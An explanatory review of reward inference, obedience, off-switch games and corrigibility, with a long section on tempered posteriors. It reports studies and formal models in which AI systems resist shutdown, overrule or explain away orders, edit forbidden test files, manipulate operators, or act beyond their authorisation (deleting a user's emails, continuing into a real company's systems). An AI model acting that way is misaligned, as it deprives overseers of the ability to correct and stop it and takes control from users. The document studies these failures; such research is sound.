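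Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the right ones, because they had more ways to explain each order as a good choice and so less reason to treat it as a mistake. Their autonomy advantage was still positive and still approached the maximum, because a robot can learn to give an irrelevant feature a weight of zero. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few.

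This is a useful argument for a broad hypothesis space, despite its drawbacks. But the extra features in the simulations were random numbers unrelated to anything the person cared about, whereas real features often vary together, as they did in the coffee-carrying study. The simulated person also made only the kind of random mistakes built into the robot's model.

### Does the robot need to know how reliable she is?

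The maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimated weights, as in Skalse and Abate's results for the Boltzmann model.

The posterior-mean robot lacks this protection, because the β it assumes determines how much a person's orders count against its prior. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that a person prefers dirt to grass by 1, and gives the other 20% to her preferring grass by 1. She orders it onto the grass. If the robot assumes β = 1, the odds that she prefers dirt fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, so it disobeys. If it assumes β = 2, the odds become about 1.8 to 1 in favour of grass, so it obeys. A maximum-likelihood robot would obey at any positive β.

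The maximum-likelihood robot is also at least as willing as any other robot of this kind to carry out a person's first order. It always obeys that order if some set of weights makes the ordered action best and the robot caps the size of the weights at a very large number. Without a cap, it could keep making the order more probable by scaling up the weights, so there would be no best estimate. A robot with a prior may reject the first order because the prior outweighs it. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that the theoretically optimal robot may be a poor choice in practice, since it is best only when its model is right.

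The protection against a wrong β requires the robot to be free to rescale the weights, which an agent choosing from a short list of candidates can't do. The robot must also apply the same β to all its evidence. If it learns from both a proxy reward and spoken orders, and overrates the care that went into the proxy relative to the orders, its actions can change.

### How an agent explains an instruction away

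In all these cases, the agent treats an instruction as one more noisy observation. If it is already confident enough in the wrong candidate, it will conclude that a person who gives a contrary order has most likely made a mistake.

Inferring intent can make an agent stubborn, as with the agent that wrongly believed its designer had tested on a map with lava. It assumed β = 1, and after reading a proxy that ignored lava, it put the odds at about 5,900 to 1 that lava carries no penalty rather than a penalty of 10. The designer now orders it to go around the lava, although crossing would save time worth 1.

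If lava were harmless, going around would reduce the reward by only 1, so the agent expects her to give the order to go around by mistake 27% of the time. If lava carried a penalty of 10, she would almost certainly give it. The order is therefore only about 3.7 times as likely if lava is harmful, and the odds that lava is harmless are still about 1,600 to 1, so the agent crosses. It will go around only when these odds drop below 9 to 1, which means she has to give the order five times.

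The more dangerous the lava, the more often the designer has to repeat her order. With a penalty of 20, the agent starts with odds of 130 million to 1 that lava is harmless and obeys only at the twelfth order. Each order is no stronger as evidence than it was with a smaller penalty, because its weight depends mainly on how small a mistake the order would be if lava were harmless.

This gets worse if the agent assumes a more reliable designer (a higher β). In the dirt and grass example, a higher β favoured obedience because the agent's initial belief came from its prior. Here that belief came from the designer's proxy, so a higher β strengthens the evidence from both the proxy and the order. With β = 5 and a lava penalty of 10, the agent doesn't obey until the ninth order.

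Even these figures hold only if the agent counts each repetition of the order as a separate decision. An agent that recognised the repetitions as one decision would count the order once and never obey. Avoiding double-counting is normally good practice, but here it would remove the designer's only way of weakening the agent's false belief.

An agent can explain away a shutdown command in the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

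### Should some instructions be beyond the reach of evidence?

The case for letting agents override instructions is that people sometimes give bad ones. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should defer to its owner when she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Instructions can also fail to cover unforeseen cases. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) describes a prompt that has a language model sort rules into hard constraints, such as protecting personal information, and soft guidelines, such as a $50 budget. The model may break a soft guideline if this serves the user's goal better, for example by going 1% over budget when the task would otherwise fail.

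The child is a less convincing example than it first appears, because the car could refuse using only a rule about who may drive it, without inferring anyone's preferences. A harder case would be an adult owner who steers towards a vehicle that the car has detected but she hasn't seen. She has the authority to give the order, but a car that always obeyed her would crash.

But an instruction is most valuable when the agent's beliefs are wrong. In the lava example, the agent used the same faulty model to form its belief and to judge the order that could have corrected it. An agent could avoid this by treating certain instructions as limits on its actions instead of evidence about the reward. It would then choose the best action the instructions allow, however confident it was in its posterior. The designer would lose whatever the agent could have gained by overruling her mistakes, but the agent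 would obey her first order to avoid the lava.

Telling the agent to assume she never makes mistakes would be a poor substitute. The climate controller would then take a single order to leave things alone as proof that its two weights cancel exactly. It could obey by breaking the tie in favour of the order, but it would also conclude that she doesn't mind the room getting hotter and more humid.

People may also want an agent to respect their instructions even when breaking them does no damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent deletes some itself, and she loses some control over her inbox even though none of the deleted emails were important. If she had been working for a client, she might also have had to answer for what the agent did. A reward that covers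 only the state of the inbox would not penalize the agent, because in effect it lacks a feature for whether the user made the decision herself.

Even when an instruction is protected from evidence, the agent still has to interpret it. An agent told to stay off the grass must decide whether this includes a muddy verge, or applies when a child has fallen on the lawn. It will rely on its beliefs about the designer's intentions, so a mistaken belief could still weaken the instruction by changing how the agent interprets it.

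Some language-model agents have justified breaking instructions by claiming that people meant something else or would accept it. These systems don't run explicit Bayesian reward inference, so the calculations above don't describe how they decide, and only their written reasoning resembles it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, and told them not to modify the test file. Qwen3.7-Plus edited the file in 18 of its 120 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9 of 120. In one of these runs, DeepSeek described the prohibition as perhaps "a standard instruction that's there for the normal case". In another, Qwen reasoned that any reasonable human auditor would understand. Ozer and Nti chose these excerpts as illustrations, so they don't show how common such reasoning is. When the researchers added that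 the specification took priority and that agents should report the conflict, none of the seven models they tested edited the file or cheated in any other way in 280 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes two runs of a hacking exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems, reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and carried on. This is a looser parallel, because the prompt had set no limits on where Claude could look and had wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

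Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should be designed to err on the side of obedience while the robots' models of people are poor. They propose a robot that obeys outright with some probability, which shrinks towards zero as it learns. This robot still eventually reaches the maximum autonomy advantage if its model is right. But if the model is missing a feature, more experience won't add it, and the robot will start overruling good orders as the probability of obeying outright falls. They also propose having the robot check for missing features before it is allowed to disobey.

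In their model, the robot can only obey or disobey, but real agents can also ask. Zhang and colleagues tested language-model agents with a simulated user who refused any proposed action that went beyond what she had authorised. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted her before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may have been more likely to ask when they were already being careful. Making the agents reason for longer had almost no effect on the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

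## Does uncertainty about the reward keep an agent willing to be shut down when its model is wrong?

If a designer can't persuade her agent not to cross the lava, she can still try to switch it off. An agent with a fixed reward function has a reason to prevent this, because it usually gets no more reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that an agent that is unsure of its reward has a reason to allow the shutdown, because the designer's decision is evidence of what she wants. But an agent with a wrong model of the designer may draw the wrong conclusion from her decision.

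### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. She knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximise her utility.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a robot, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. If Rob books at once, the expected value is 40. If it asks first and Alice answers correctly, there is a 90% chance that she accepts a booking worth 45 on average and a 10% chance that she refuses, so the expected value is 40.5. Asking is slightly better even though Rob is already 90% sure she will accept.

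If the human always decides correctly, the benefit of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. For the hotel, these are 40.5 and 0.5. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a small chance that she will decide wrongly is enough to make it bypass her.

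A robot that is unsure of U may also bypass a human who makes mistakes. If an action will either help or harm her by the same amount, the robot does best by waiting for her to decide only if she is more likely to decide correctly than it is. For example, if the stakes are +2 or −2 and she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she decides correctly 88% of the time. The robot then waits if it is 80% sure the action will help, but goes ahead if it is 95% sure.

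In the hotel example, Alice must be far more reliable for Rob to defer to her, because Rob expects her to lose much more from missing a good booking than from getting a bad one. Neth calculates that Rob will book without asking if her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading. If the chance is 2%, her refusal would lower Rob's probability that she likes the hotel to about 16%. Rob would treat the refusal as evidence but still book, because it expects her to gain 45 if she likes the hotel and lose only 5 if she doesn't.

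Neth's main objection is that Rob's decision now depends on its prior. Rob was made uncertain so that designers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want, but choosing the right prior over what people want is presumably just as hard. Designers can't avoid the problem by making the robot extremely unsure either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty made their robot more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

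The result also assumes that the game has one round and that asking the human carries no penalty. In the 100-round game that Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, if the human responds to a proposal by telling the robot to shut down, the robot does better by staying on, doing nothing for that round and proposing something else in the next. They fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". They also suggest that such failures may be fairly mild, since the robot pauses instead of doing what the human has just rejected.

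### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes serious failures. In its games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the human's preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ, and the robot tries to infer it from her orders. But the robot doesn't consider the 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

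| Robot's reward function | θ | Probability | Robot's action | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 |

The last case contributes −2.5 to the expected value, which is −1.05 in total even if she gives the best possible orders. She can't change that case, because the faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54 and so prefers it whatever it learns about θ. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because the error is in the formula that uses θ.

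Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the human can press after the robot chooses the risky action but before any harm occurs. The faulty robot ignores her request to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0, and the robot expects at least 2 from carrying on, so no value of θ could explain the request. The robot assumes that she occasionally gives random orders, so it treats the request as one. The guarantee in the off-switch game, like the similar theorem by Milli and colleagues, requires a correct posterior, so it doesn't cover this robot.

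Carey chose the size of the loss, and the games show only that such a failure is possible. If the worst-case loss were less than 29 instead of 50, the human would gain on average even without a button. But he notes that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate could cause the same kind of failure.

### Hard-coding the button

In the next game, the robot always obeys a shutdown order, whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it chooses the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9. She could raise this to 1.45 by ordering the risky action whenever θ is 0, since even the faulty robot does no harm then.

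This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the place where the button works. The robot knows that it will obey a shutdown order and that she sometimes gives orders by mistake, so a faulty robot expects to do better by avoiding that place. The 5% chance of losing 50 then makes the expected value negative again.

Engineers could give the robot a large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot would then no longer avoid the button, but a working robot would shut down too, and the human would get 0.

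Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward for shutdown more carefully. When the robot shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected if it had stayed on, so it should have no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. In Carey's version, the shutdown reward matches what the robot expects once it has reached the button. If going around the button gives the robot slightly less reward, it goes past the button, and the human can get 0.9 again. If going around gives it slightly more, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it goes around and the expected value is negative. Engineers could instead match the shutdown reward to the best route that avoids shutdown, but the robot would then be exactly indifferent and its choice would be undefined. If the human broke these ties, she would decide everything whenever shutdown was possible, which defeats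 the purpose of an autonomous robot.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) examines a later version called causal indifference. The agent plans both for a shutdown request and for no request, and ignores its own influence on which happens. If the penalty for staying on after a request is large enough, the agent should pass up a small gain from bypassing the button, because bypassing it would leave the agent unable to comply. But it has no reason to keep the operator well informed. In one of the paper's examples, agents using either kind of indifference manipulate the operator, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown when she wants it. The average result is −1/4, worse than the 0 she would get by never using the agent.

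Indifference can also make agents less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a related method that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In his example, an agent collects coins for two steps but can extend its run to five steps by pressing a button. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, no matter how many extra coins the longer run offers.

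Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't depend on engineers getting the whole prior and reward function right. He proposes a small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough to verify rigorously. The rest of the agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it. His own games suggest that these incentives are harder to get right than the module, because engineers can verify the module by itself, but whether the robot bypasses it depends on a reward function that may be faulty. Carey thinks such a system could be described within an assistance game, but he doesn't construct one.

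### Could a broader prior absorb the error?

A defender of reward inference could reply that the robot should have allowed for a sign error. In the comments on their post, Gleave points out that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, the creators of CIRL never believed it would keep a robot corrigible under Carey's assumptions.

The reply works well for this particular error. Suppose the faulty robot assigns a 10% probability to its formula having the wrong sign, and assumes that 1% of the human's orders are random. Before she says anything, it assigns a 5% probability to the risky action leaving her worse off by 50. A single order to take the safe action raises that probability to 91%, and the robot obeys. Even if it assigned a sign error a probability of only one in a million, it would obey her third order, provided it treated each order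 as a separate decision.

However, this works only because someone thought of sign errors in advance. Carey answers that a robot protected this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will use approximations, which engineers would have to implement without bugs and choose so that the robot could still learn every important parameter in unforeseen situations. Neth points out that the off-switch game assumes the robot is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that has to allow for errors in its own updating can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

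Some errors also lie outside the reward function. Carey describes a robot that mistakes two different actions for one. The human always chooses the better of the two, and the robot predicts her choices perfectly because it sees only one action. It would therefore pass a test like the one Milli and colleagues proposed, which lets a robot overrule a person only if it can predict her orders accurately. But when it acts for itself, it always performs the worse action. If the better one was shutting down, it would ignore shutdown orders permanently. A broader prior over rewards wouldn't help, because the robot can't assign different values to actions it doesn't distinguish.

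### What a guarantee requires

Carey and Everitt set out conditions under which an agent in an assistance game does shut down when it should. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever this would be better for the human, judged by the information she has. They prove that four conditions are enough:

- The agent's observations tell it her preferences with certainty.
- The agent can reliably bring about its own shutdown.
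- She never requests shutdown when staying on would be better.
- The agent knows whatever she has observed about the situation.

The proof also assumes that the agent maximises the human's actual utility, so it excludes Carey's faulty robot. A shutdown-aligned agent may still disobey her if it has found another way to work out what she wants.

They therefore define a stricter property, shutdown instructability. An agent with this property always obeys a shutdown request, ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever she needs to, and never makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm. An example shows why this is safer when the agent's model of her may be wrong. An agent can manipulate the human before she reports which of three things she wants, and two models of her predict different effects on her report. An agent in an assistance game manipulates her, then corrects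 for the distortion predicted by the model it finds more probable. It gets more than 2/3 on average if that model is right and −2/3 if the other is. An agent that doesn't manipulate her and follows her report gets 2/3 under both models.

Engineers could impose these requirements directly, as limits on what the agent may do. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this is difficult because two of the three refer to the human's true utility, and engineers who could specify that would hardly need her instructions. Only obedience avoids this problem, though it still requires a definition of shutdown, which isn't simple for an agent that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents. But obedience depends less on knowing what people want than the other two do, which favours hard-coding it.

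### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

Even an agent with no faults may have good reason to act without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

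| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes only when she has version 2.0, and the average result is 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which raises the average to 1.75. Both are rational and want the same thing, yet under the best plan she has no chance to stop the assistant in half of all cases. Requiring the assistant to always ask would lower the average result by 0.75.

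Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows. When the user doesn't, giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often. So a designer can't assume that an agent that acts without deferring has a faulty model, or that informing the user better will make the agent defer more.

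### Is a shutdown request a warning?

Thorstad argues that formal work on shutdown often ignores the evidence that a shutdown request provides. He discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley in which an agent that expects better results from staying on will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad adds an earlier stage in which a person asks the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that staying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human preferences may then prefer to shut down.

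The off-switch game relies on this reasoning, which fails when the robot has Carey's sign error. The faulty robot can't take the request as a warning, because nothing in its model would make staying on harmful. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to be so badly confused about human preferences, even after an emphatic request, has to argue for that assumption. Carey doesn't argue for it in his games; he stipulates the 10% chance of an error. But Thorstad is asking only whether people could shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. Designers also need to be able to shut agents down for lesser faults, and ordinary programming mistakes are common enough to plan for.

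Experiments with language models are again only indirectly relevant. Thorstad reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2%. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and all three complied every time.

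## Does weakening the update protect against a wrong designer model?

An agent that overrules orders or ignores a shutdown request may be trusting its earlier evidence too much. One repair is to make it learn less from that evidence. Statisticians do this by tempering, which means raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

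At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. In between, every piece of evidence counts for less, so a likelihood ratio of 100 becomes 10 at η = 0.5. In the two-candidate example, five copies of one template raised the odds from 7.4:1 to about 22,000:1. Setting η = 0.2 restores the correct odds, because (7.4⁵)^0.2 = 7.4.

Tempering would also help the agent that wrongly believed its designer had tested on lava and didn't go around until her fifth order. With a lava penalty of 10, η = 0.2 would cut its odds that lava is harmless from 5,900 to 1 to 5.7 to 1. The agent would still think lava was probably harmless, but it would go around without any order, because crossing gains only 1 if lava is harmless and loses 9 if it isn't. With a penalty of 20, it would go around after one order instead of twelve if it tempered only the evidence from the proxy, and after four if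 it tempered her orders as well.

### Why η need not be 1

If the likelihood is correct, Bayes' rule gives the right probabilities and tempering only throws away information. The case for tempering a wrong likelihood comes from the optimisation that Jewson describes, which trades fit to the data against closeness to the prior. With η setting the balance, the agent chooses the probabilities q for its candidates that minimise

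η × (average of −log likelihood under q) + KL divergence of q from the prior

Suppose the proxy has a probability of 0.9 under one candidate and 0.1 under another, and both have equal priors.

| Probability given to the first candidate | Total penalty at η = 1 | Total penalty at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The penalty is lowest at 90% when η = 1, which gives the ordinary posterior, and at 75% when η = 0.5. The reason to prefer η = 1 comes from assuming that the likelihood is correct, not from the optimisation, and that assumption fails when the designer model is misspecified.

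A more direct argument for weakening the update comes from Medina and colleagues. According to the genetics paper *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, they showed that tempering a wrong model brings its posterior closer to that of a more flexible, correct model.

### Choosing η by prediction

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes, which works as follows:

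1. List some values of η to try. They used 25 values between 1 and 1/256.
2. For each η, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. Score every candidate by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the next observation, and average the scores using the tempered posterior.
4. Add up these averages and choose the η with the lowest total. If several values tie, choose the largest.

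An ordinary Bayesian approach would reverse step 3, blending the candidates' predictions first and then scoring the blend. But a blend can predict well even when every candidate is wrong. For example, an equal mixture of "40% heads" and "60% heads" predicts 50% heads, which is correct for a fair coin. Grünwald and van Ommen found that scoring the blend tends to select an η close to 1, which doesn't solve the problem.

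SafeBayes predicted well on the flat-line data that had misled ordinary Bayesian inference, choosing an η of about 0.4 from 100 points. In larger tests of the same kind, it needed about twice as much data as it did with a correct model. This is about what one would expect of a good method, since half the points were identical and carried little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

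In these tests, tempering improved both the answer and the stated uncertainty. It could improve the answer because the best curve was among the candidates and had the smallest KL divergence, but the ordinary posterior had not concentrated on it. If the designer has a bad habit, however, the candidate with the smallest divergence may be the wrong reward.

### Choosing η by tolerance or by coverage

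Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from how much error the analyst expects in the data. Their coarsened posterior doesn't ask which candidates would produce exactly the observed data, but which would produce data close to it. They measure closeness by KL divergence. The analyst is unsure how large a divergence to tolerate, and describes that uncertainty with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/α. For n observations, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

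η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

With few observations η is close to 1. With many it approaches α/n, so the data never count for more than about α observations.

Miller and Dunson give the example of testing whether a coin is fair when recording errors might shift the share of heads by about two percentage points, which corresponds to α = 1,250. The analyst starts with even odds between a fair coin and one of unknown bias. If 51% of 100,000 tosses land heads, the probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million under Bayes' rule but 96% under their formula. If 56% land heads, which is well outside the two-point margin, their formula gives 0.4%.

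The method therefore ignores small discrepancies and still responds to large ones, but someone has to decide what counts as small. *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations* set α to 500 because simulations indicated that this was the largest value that still had a modest effect.

Other methods choose η so that 95% credible intervals are right about 95% of the time. For the analyst who assumed a standard deviation of 1 when it was 3, the right η is 1/9, which makes the intervals three times as wide. But Jewson notes that one η can't generally correct the uncertainty about every quantity. If a designer is careless about grass but careful about travel time, an η low enough for grass will make the agent needlessly unsure about travel time.

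### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, studied the effects of choosing η from the data. They compared five ways of choosing η in simulated regressions with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations, where the model was either correct or left out a relevant variable.

- SafeBayes and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests predictions on each observation in turn, settled on a roughly constant η.
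- Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the blended prediction, chose an η that shrank about as fast as 1/n when the model was wrong. When the model was correct, about half its choices were effectively infinite, which puts all the probability on the best-fitting value. A variant that approximates the posterior behaved the same way.
- Splitting the data into a training set and a test set also gave an effectively infinite η about half the time, whether or not the model was correct.

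The method used to choose η can matter a great deal. On real data from a wage survey, Bayesian cross-validation always chose an effectively infinite η, while SafeBayes, which can't go above 1, stayed close to 1.

Ray and colleagues prove that if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the tempered posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting value, with variance proportional to 1/(ηn). If η shrinks as fast as 1/n, this can fail, because the evidence stops accumulating and the prior keeps its influence. Coarsening deliberately shrinks η at this rate, because Miller and Dunson want some uncertainty to remain however much data arrives. For the posterior mean to match the best-fitting value closely enough to share its large-sample accuracy, η must shrink more slowly still, at a rate slower than 1/√n.

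These theorems cover values of η that depend on the data in almost any way, which makes them more realistic than earlier results for a fixed η. But they require large samples and do not show whether the best-fitting reward is the one the designer wants.

### Is tempering the same as assuming a less reliable designer?

For an agent that uses the maximum-entropy shortcut from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, tempering by η is exactly the same as replacing β with ηβ. Writing Z(w) for the shortcut's normalising integral, ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, we get

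( [exp(w·φ̃) / Z(w)]^β )^η = [exp(w·φ̃) / Z(w)]^(ηβ)

An agent that assumes β = 50 and tempers by 0.2 pretends to have seen ten demonstrations instead of fifty.

The exact IRD likelihood behaves differently. Let φᵢ be the average features of the behaviour that proxy i produces, and let the sums run over every proxy the designer could have written.

Tempering by η: exp(ηβ w·φ̃) / [Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)]^η

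Replacing β with ηβ: exp(ηβ w·φ̃) / Σ exp(ηβ w·φᵢ)

Only the denominators differ, but the mismatch can vary from one candidate reward to another, and this can change which candidate the agent favours. Suppose the designer chooses from ten possible proxies. Under one candidate reward, eight proxies lead to a route worth 0, one to a route worth 2, and one to a route worth 3. Under the other candidate, all ten are worth the same. She writes the proxy for the route worth 2 under the first candidate.

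| Agent's assumption | Conclusion with equal priors |
|---|---|
| β = 3, no tempering | 2.1 to 1 that she doesn't care |
| β = 3, tempered by η = 1/3 | 1.3 to 1 that she doesn't care |
| β = 1, no tempering | 2.1 to 1 that she cares |

At β = 3, a designer who cared would almost certainly have found the best proxy, so choosing the second best suggests that she was indifferent. At β = 1, a designer who cared could easily miss the best proxy, so avoiding the eight bad ones counts for more, and the same choice suggests that she cared. Tempering can't produce this reversal, because raising two likelihoods to the same positive power never changes which is larger.

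The two repairs therefore suit different errors. An agent that has overrated the designer's care should lower β, which corrects its model of the designer. If it has instead counted one decision several times, its model of each decision may be fine, and it should temper the update.

### A wider posterior around the wrong reward

When the priors are equal, tempering doesn't change which reward the agent considers most probable. For the designer who wants reward B but writes proxy A 70% of the time, tempering with η = 0.2 still gives odds of about 9 million to 1 in favour of reward A after a hundred proxies in that proportion. A coarsened posterior with α = 5 also favours reward A, but less strongly, because its odds level off at about 55 to 1.

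White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, warn that tempering and related methods don't necessarily stop a posterior from narrowing around a wrong answer. They study an alternative that chooses probabilities so that the blended prediction fits the data. With enough proxies from this designer, it would keep about 24% on reward B, because a blend of 76% reward A and 24% reward B predicts her habit exactly. A worst-case planner would then almost certainly take reward B into account. However, the method needs many proxies, because her habit has to show up in the data.

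Tempering also can't add a missing candidate. Even at η = 0, the robot that measures only brightness would be certain that lava is worth exactly the average of soil and sand.

A tempered agent also relies more on its prior, which may be wrong too. If it starts out believing that its designer prefers dirt, giving her orders less weight makes it slower to learn that she prefers grass. A wider posterior also makes a worst-case planner more cautious, and so less useful.

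### One proxy and no observed reward

Most methods for choosing η can't do so from a single proxy. SafeBayes makes its first prediction from the prior, which is the same for every η, so all the values tie. The tie-breaking rule then selects η = 1, and the agent doesn't temper. Treating the proxy as β demonstrations doesn't help, because identical copies confirm one another and SafeBayes again selects η = 1. Cross-validation has no data left after holding out the only proxy.

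Coarsening can at least supply a smaller β. If the agent treats the β imagined demonstrations as its n observations, the formula replaces β with αβ/(α + β), which is always less than α. With α = 10, an assumed β of 30 becomes 7.5 and a β of 1,000 becomes 9.9. This would protect against a β that is far too large, but the engineer has to choose α without evidence, much as she had to choose β.

Choosing η is easier when an agent can observe how well it is doing. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, study agents that look for the highest point of an unknown function by testing one input at a time. Their method lowers η when prediction errors are larger than the model expects, and raises it again as predictions improve. In an illustration with fixed values of η, a search with η = 0.1 found a value of about 0.97 by the tenth step, while searches with η =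 0.5 and η = 1 reached only about 0.82 because they kept testing the same region. Li and Luo also show that a lower η isn't always better, since it reduces only the part of their error bound that comes from noise.

Their agents receive a noisy measurement of what they are trying to maximise, but an agent that infers rewards never observes the true reward. Even with many proxies, it can check only how well it predicts what the designer writes. For the designer with the 70% habit, reward A predicts her proxies better than reward B does. The SafeBayes score is therefore lowest, on average, at η = 1, so the method would not weaken the evidence for the wrong reward.

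No one appears to have published a test of tempering on rewards inferred from a designer's proxy. Researchers could run one by giving people a known objective, asking them to write proxy rewards for it, and finding the η at which rewards that the agent assigns 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. That η would suit other designers only if they made similar mistakes.

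## Can an agent learn the designer model, or combine several, instead of assuming one?

Tempering keeps the agent's designer model but gives it less weight. A more ambitious repair is to let the agent learn from data how its designer turns wishes into reward functions. The agent could also use several designer models, in the hope that they won't all be wrong in the same way.

### Why behaviour doesn't separate wants from mistakes

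*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the main obstacle to learning a designer model. The paper explains a person's behaviour by a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns the reward into action, including her skill, biases and mistakes. When the behaviour is writing a reward function, the planner is the designer model.

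Suppose a designer writes proxies for many maps, and each proxy sends the robot along the shortest route. At least three explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she writes proxies | What an agent serving her would do |
|---|---|---|
| Short routes | Always picks the best proxy | Take the shortest route |
| Long routes | Always picks the worst proxy | Take the longest route |
| Nothing in particular | Favours the shortest route out of habit, whatever she wants | Anything |

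More maps wouldn't help, because these three explanations predict the same proxy on every map. By contrast, an agent that is unsure about lava can learn from a map with lava. Any reward can fit the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Without some assumption about the planner, whatever the agent does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

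Preferring the simplest explanation may not identify the right reward and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both together. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can reproduce it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The planner that ignores the reward needs little more than that program, so it is one of the simplest explanations. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds very little to a program's length. Even a small difference in length can matter, since a prior that halves with each extra bit makes a program ten bits longer about 1,000 times less probable, but which of two programs is shorter depends on the programming language.

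A sensible account of a real person is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer. Their evidence is that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

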